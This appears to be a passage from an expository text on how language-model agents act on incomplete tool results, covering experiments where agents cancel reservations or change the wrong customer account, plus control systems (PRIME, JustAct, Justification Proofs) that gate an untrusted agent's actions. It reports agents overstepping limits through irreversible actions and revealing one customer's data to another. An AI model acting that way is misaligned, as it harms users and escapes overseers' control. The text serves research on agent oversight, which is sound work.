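An agent's choice is harder to judge when its tool is misleading. Suppose the tool's description implies that the search lists every match, but it returns only the first. An agent that trusts the description has a well-grounded but false belief that only one reservation matches. Judged by the tool's actual behaviour, the claim is open and cancelling is over-reach. Zhao and colleagues interpret their results by the actual behaviour, but accept that such a case tests the interface more than the agent. An assessment of how well the agent chose should probably count the description as part of its evidence, but the tool's actual behaviour matters for whether Sophia Silva's booking is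 safe.

### When lookups cannot tell two situations apart

No agent can be more careful in exactly the situations that call for care if nothing it may look up distinguishes them from the others. Zhao and colleagues prove this for pairs of worlds, where a world consists of the records, the tools, the user and the operator's standing instructions. Two worlds with the same request are observationally equivalent if, whatever has happened so far, every lookup that the agent may use returns results with the same probabilities in both. Let α be the probability that the agent acts before it asks its first question. Then α is the same in both worlds:

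1. At the start, the agent has the same text in both worlds.
2. Its next move depends only on this text, so each possible move has the same probability in both.
3. If the move is a lookup, each result also has the same probability in both.
4. The agent's text therefore has the same probabilities after every lookup, up to the moment when it either acts or asks.

When two worlds are only nearly alike, let ε be the largest difference between them in the probability of any set of transcripts up to that moment. The two values of α then differ by at most ε. In a hypothetical example, if ε is 0.05 and an agent cancels without asking in 98 per cent of cases with one matching reservation, it also does so in at least 93 per cent of cases with two.

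A related result covers added safeguards, such as a line in the agent's instructions or a second program that reviews the transcript before the action. If the safeguard has no lookups of its own, it lowers α by the same amount in two equivalent worlds. It can make the agent ask more often, but equally often whether there is one reservation or two. To do better, a designer has to add a new source of information, just as a monitor on car A needs a separate sensor to detect a stuck radar.

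### What agents do with one match or two

Zhao and colleagues tested 36 language models from many vendors on 16 tasks like the one about Sophia Silva. Each agent had a search tool, a tool for opening a record and one irreversible action, and its instructions stated only its role. In most conditions, each agent ran each task five times. The researchers also tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra, the newest Claude and GPT models available to them in October 2026.

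| What the search returns | Claim that only one record matches | Earlier agents that acted | Newest models that acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only match | settled | 80% | 96–100% |
| The first of two matches | open | 79% | 93–100% |
| The first of two, with a note that others may match | open | 79% | 3–14% |
| The first of two, with the limit stated only in the tool's description | open | 84% | 38–81% |
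| The first of two, with a count of two | refuted | 54% | 0% |
| Both matches | refuted | 20% | 0% |

The percentages are shares of runs. A count of two refutes the claim as well as a list of both records does, but the earlier agents acted far more often after the count. They could have opened the second record with one more search. In most runs they did not, and they acted in about three quarters of those runs. Agents that opened it rarely acted. The newest models always opened the second record and never acted.

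More reasoning can make an agent check more records. Raising the reasoning effort of one earlier model, gpt-oss-120b, from low to high increased the share of runs in which it opened the second record from under 10 per cent to over 90 per cent. At high effort, it acted in fewer than 5 per cent of runs with two matches, but still in nearly all runs with one match.

It also helped to add a line of instructions telling the agents to ask when a description fitted more than one record or a record contradicted the user. When the agents saw a count of two matches, this line reduced how often they acted from 54 to 9 per cent. When they saw only the first match, it made most agents more cautious, but each agent still acted about as often with two matching records as with one, as the theorem about safeguards predicts.

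What the user says can change an agent's behaviour even when the records stay the same. In one set of tasks, the user asked the agent to delete or deactivate something, such as a folder, and the record showed that it still contained one item. Among the 27 agents that reliably acted when a folder really was empty, 67 per cent of runs ended with the agent acting if the user said nothing about whether the folder was empty, but only 28 per cent did if the user wrongly said it was. In the reservation tasks, adding "There is only one" had the opposite effect. Among the 18 agents that reliably acted on a single match, it raised the share of runs in which they acted after a count of two from 65 to 78 per cent.

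Zhao and colleagues suggest that earlier agents check a claim about the record they are about to change, but accept a claim about any other record without checking unless they can see that record. If so, an agent's evidence is a poor guide to what it believes. Many of the agents behaved as though the user's claim were true, even though a count of two refutes it under the definition.

The tasks were artificial, and the absolute rates depend on the wording of the instructions. A second experiment used an existing benchmark of conversations with a retailer's customers. For each customer in 87 tasks, the researchers added another customer with the same name and zip code. The benchmark's lookup returns only the first match. When the added customer came first, 13 earlier agents changed the wrong account in 23 per cent of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about 20 per cent.

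Returning both accounts reduced wrong changes, but the agents often revealed one customer's data to the other. The best lookup returned nothing until the user supplied a street address that matched one account. This made wrong changes impossible, as long as users knew their address and gave it truthfully. With this lookup, agents completed 66.5 per cent of tasks, compared with 66.0 per cent when no other customer had the same name. A standard for agents therefore applies partly to the people who build their tools.

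Opening a second record is an epistemic action, the term *Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) uses for an action that improves the evidence for a later decision without advancing the task. The paper's example is turning a whole Rubik's Cube to see a hidden side. The paper adds that an auditor can't tell from a log of tool calls what each call was for. To judge whether an agent made a check for the right reason, the auditor also needs a record of the pending decision, the evidence before and after the check, and what the agent expected to learn.

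### PRIME: deciding beforehand what counts as enough

The look-or-ask standard requires someone to work out which claims lie behind a request. PRIME, a system described by Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *PRIME*, requires people or a model to write down in advance what evidence suffices for each conclusion. In their example, a company uses an agent to decide whether a report of a software vulnerability is ready for investigation. The company accepts a report that has a description and either

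- a severity rating and an advisory that a curator has reviewed, or
- a published security advisory with a link.

Each complete combination of checks is an evidence route. An agent that finds no curator's review can go wrong by accepting the report anyway, or by settling for a weaker conclusion, such as "the report has a description", without looking for the link. PRIME handles both errors with a program separate from the agent:

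1. It fixes the routes before the agent checks anything, so a failed check cannot lead to a change in the requirements.
2. It records each check in a ledger as unknown, established true or established false.
3. It refuses any conclusion that the ledger does not authorise.
4. It tells the agent which unfinished route could still lead to the strongest conclusion. If the agent stops early, the program can run the remaining checks itself.

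The rule for authorisation is

Auth(z) = {c : the ledger z completes a route to c or to a stronger conclusion}

Khosravi and Huo prove that the user sees only authorised conclusions, however the agent behaves, provided the separate program records the checks faithfully and the final text expresses nothing more. Anyone with the routes and the ledger can repeat the test without trusting the agent.

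However, an authorised conclusion can be false. Authorisation compares the ledger with the routes, and neither has to be right. A curator may have approved a bad advisory, or the company may have been wrong to accept a link as enough. Khosravi and Huo show that

Pr(the user sees an unjustified conclusion) ≤ Pr(the routes are wrong) + Pr(a check records a wrong value)

where "unjustified" means by the standard that the company intended. If the terms on the right are at most 0.01 and 0.02, at most 3 per cent of reviews end in such a conclusion. (These figures are invented.) The inequality doesn't reduce either kind of error, but it separates them, so a company can test its rules and its checks independently. An agent's reasoning no longer appears as a source of error, because the program refuses whatever the ledger doesn't support.

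The experiment used 480 tasks built from public records of software vulnerabilities, clinical trials, drug recalls and company finances. An agent given the requirements reported unjustified conclusions on 26.7 per cent of the tasks, and PRIME reported none. PRIME's result was to be expected, since the researchers' code generated both the rules and the correct answers. The other agent's result is more informative, because it shows that giving an agent a rule does not ensure that the agent follows it.

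Refusing bad conclusions also had a drawback. Each task had three possible conclusions, worth 33.3, 66.7 and 100 points if the records supported them. With refusal alone, the language model Qwen2.5-32B averaged 30.1 points, often because it stopped too early. Directing it to unfinished routes raised the average to 45.5, and letting the program run the remaining checks raised it to 59.2, the highest score possible with those records. Without any tools, the same model scored 30.3 but reported an unsupported conclusion on 42.1 per cent of tasks.

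Most of the gain thus came from work that an ordinary program could do. Khosravi and Huo accept that a script is a reasonable alternative when the location of every record is known and every check is mechanical. An agent becomes useful when someone first has to find the evidence. The method also depends on people being able to list the acceptable routes, which is easier for a vulnerability report than for a lane change.

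### Records of permission

Other systems apply the same idea to actions. JustAct, by Esterhuyse, Müller and van Binsbergen (2025), in *JustAct*, is a framework for organisations that share sensitive data, such as hospitals. Each action carries a set of messages that contain policies, and it is permitted if it meets three conditions:

- Valid: the policies in its messages, taken together, do not produce an error.
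- Sourced: the author of each message has actually stated it.
- Based: the messages include one that the participants currently agree on.

In the paper's example, the participants have agreed to Amy's rule "error if bob reads data1". Bob wants to read the data, so he adds a statement that he does. The rule and the statement together produce an error, so the action is invalid. If that rule is the only agreement, Bob cannot leave it out either, because the action would then have no agreed basis.

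Agents can act without knowing everyone's policies in full, since an auditor needs only the action's own messages and the current agreements. Esterhuyse and colleagues prove that later statements cannot make a permitted action forbidden as long as its agreement remains in force, which protects Bob from rule changes after he acts. But the conditions don't require him to include every statement that counts against him. Unless the agreement deals with this, he can include only the favourable ones, which a condition on defeat would not allow.

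JustAct gives "justification" a special meaning, in which an action justifies an effect if it produces the effect and is permitted. This definition does not involve the agent's beliefs, and the framework does not specify how the agent chooses its actions.

*Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026) applies a similar approach to agents that manage cloud computers. Before an important action, the system produces a Justification Proof, a record containing the proposed change, the circumstances at the time, the applicable policies, a risk assessment and the limits of any permission. If an agent proposes to shut down a server, the record includes the server's traffic, its owner and the other systems that depend on it. Several independent evaluators examine the record. If they approve, the system issues a temporary permission for that action on that server only.

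A Justification Proof provides something definite to examine, in place of a vague claim such as "the instance appears unused". Despite its name, it doesn't prove that the action is right. The traffic figures may be out of date, and He and Yu use several evaluators partly because one of them may miss this.

### Whether a record can state the system's reasons

He and Yu treat the agent as untrusted and want auditors to be able to judge its action again without reconstructing its thinking. The record they propose, a Justification Proof, therefore replaces the agent's reasons. They say explicitly that it is neither an explanation in ordinary language nor a transcript of the agent's reasoning.

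Suppose two agents propose to shut down the same idle server. One has checked the traffic and would have left a busy server alone. The other shuts down every third server on a list. The circumstances and policies are the same, so the system can produce the same Justification Proof for both. Likewise, when PRIME finishes a review after its agent has stopped, the conclusion may rest on checks that the agent never requested. The ledger records why the conclusion was acceptable, but those reasons did not come from the agent.

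The record still arguably contains the reasons of the larger system, which consists of the agent and its control program. If the control program refuses every action that lacks a complete record, the record helps explain why the server went down. It explains why the system allowed the action, but not why the agent proposed it.

For many purposes the first explanation is enough. A company that wants to prevent unauthorised changes needs a control that works whether or not the agent is careful, and it would be unwise to rely on probes or stated reasons instead. The agent's own reasons matter more for actions the control does not cover. The agent that shuts down every third server will do damage as soon as someone gives it a tool that bypasses the control program, and nobody could predict this from its perfect record.

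The best available way to find those reasons is probably to change the evidence and see whether the agent's behaviour changes, as soid does for simpler programs. Investigators can restart a language-model agent from just before it cancelled a reservation, replace the search result with one that lists both matches, and let it continue. Because the model chooses its words partly at random, they have to run both the original and the changed version many times and compare how often it cancels. If it cancels much less often when it sees both reservations, its choice depended on seeing only one. If it cancels just as often, seeing only one was not its reason, even if it wrote that it was.
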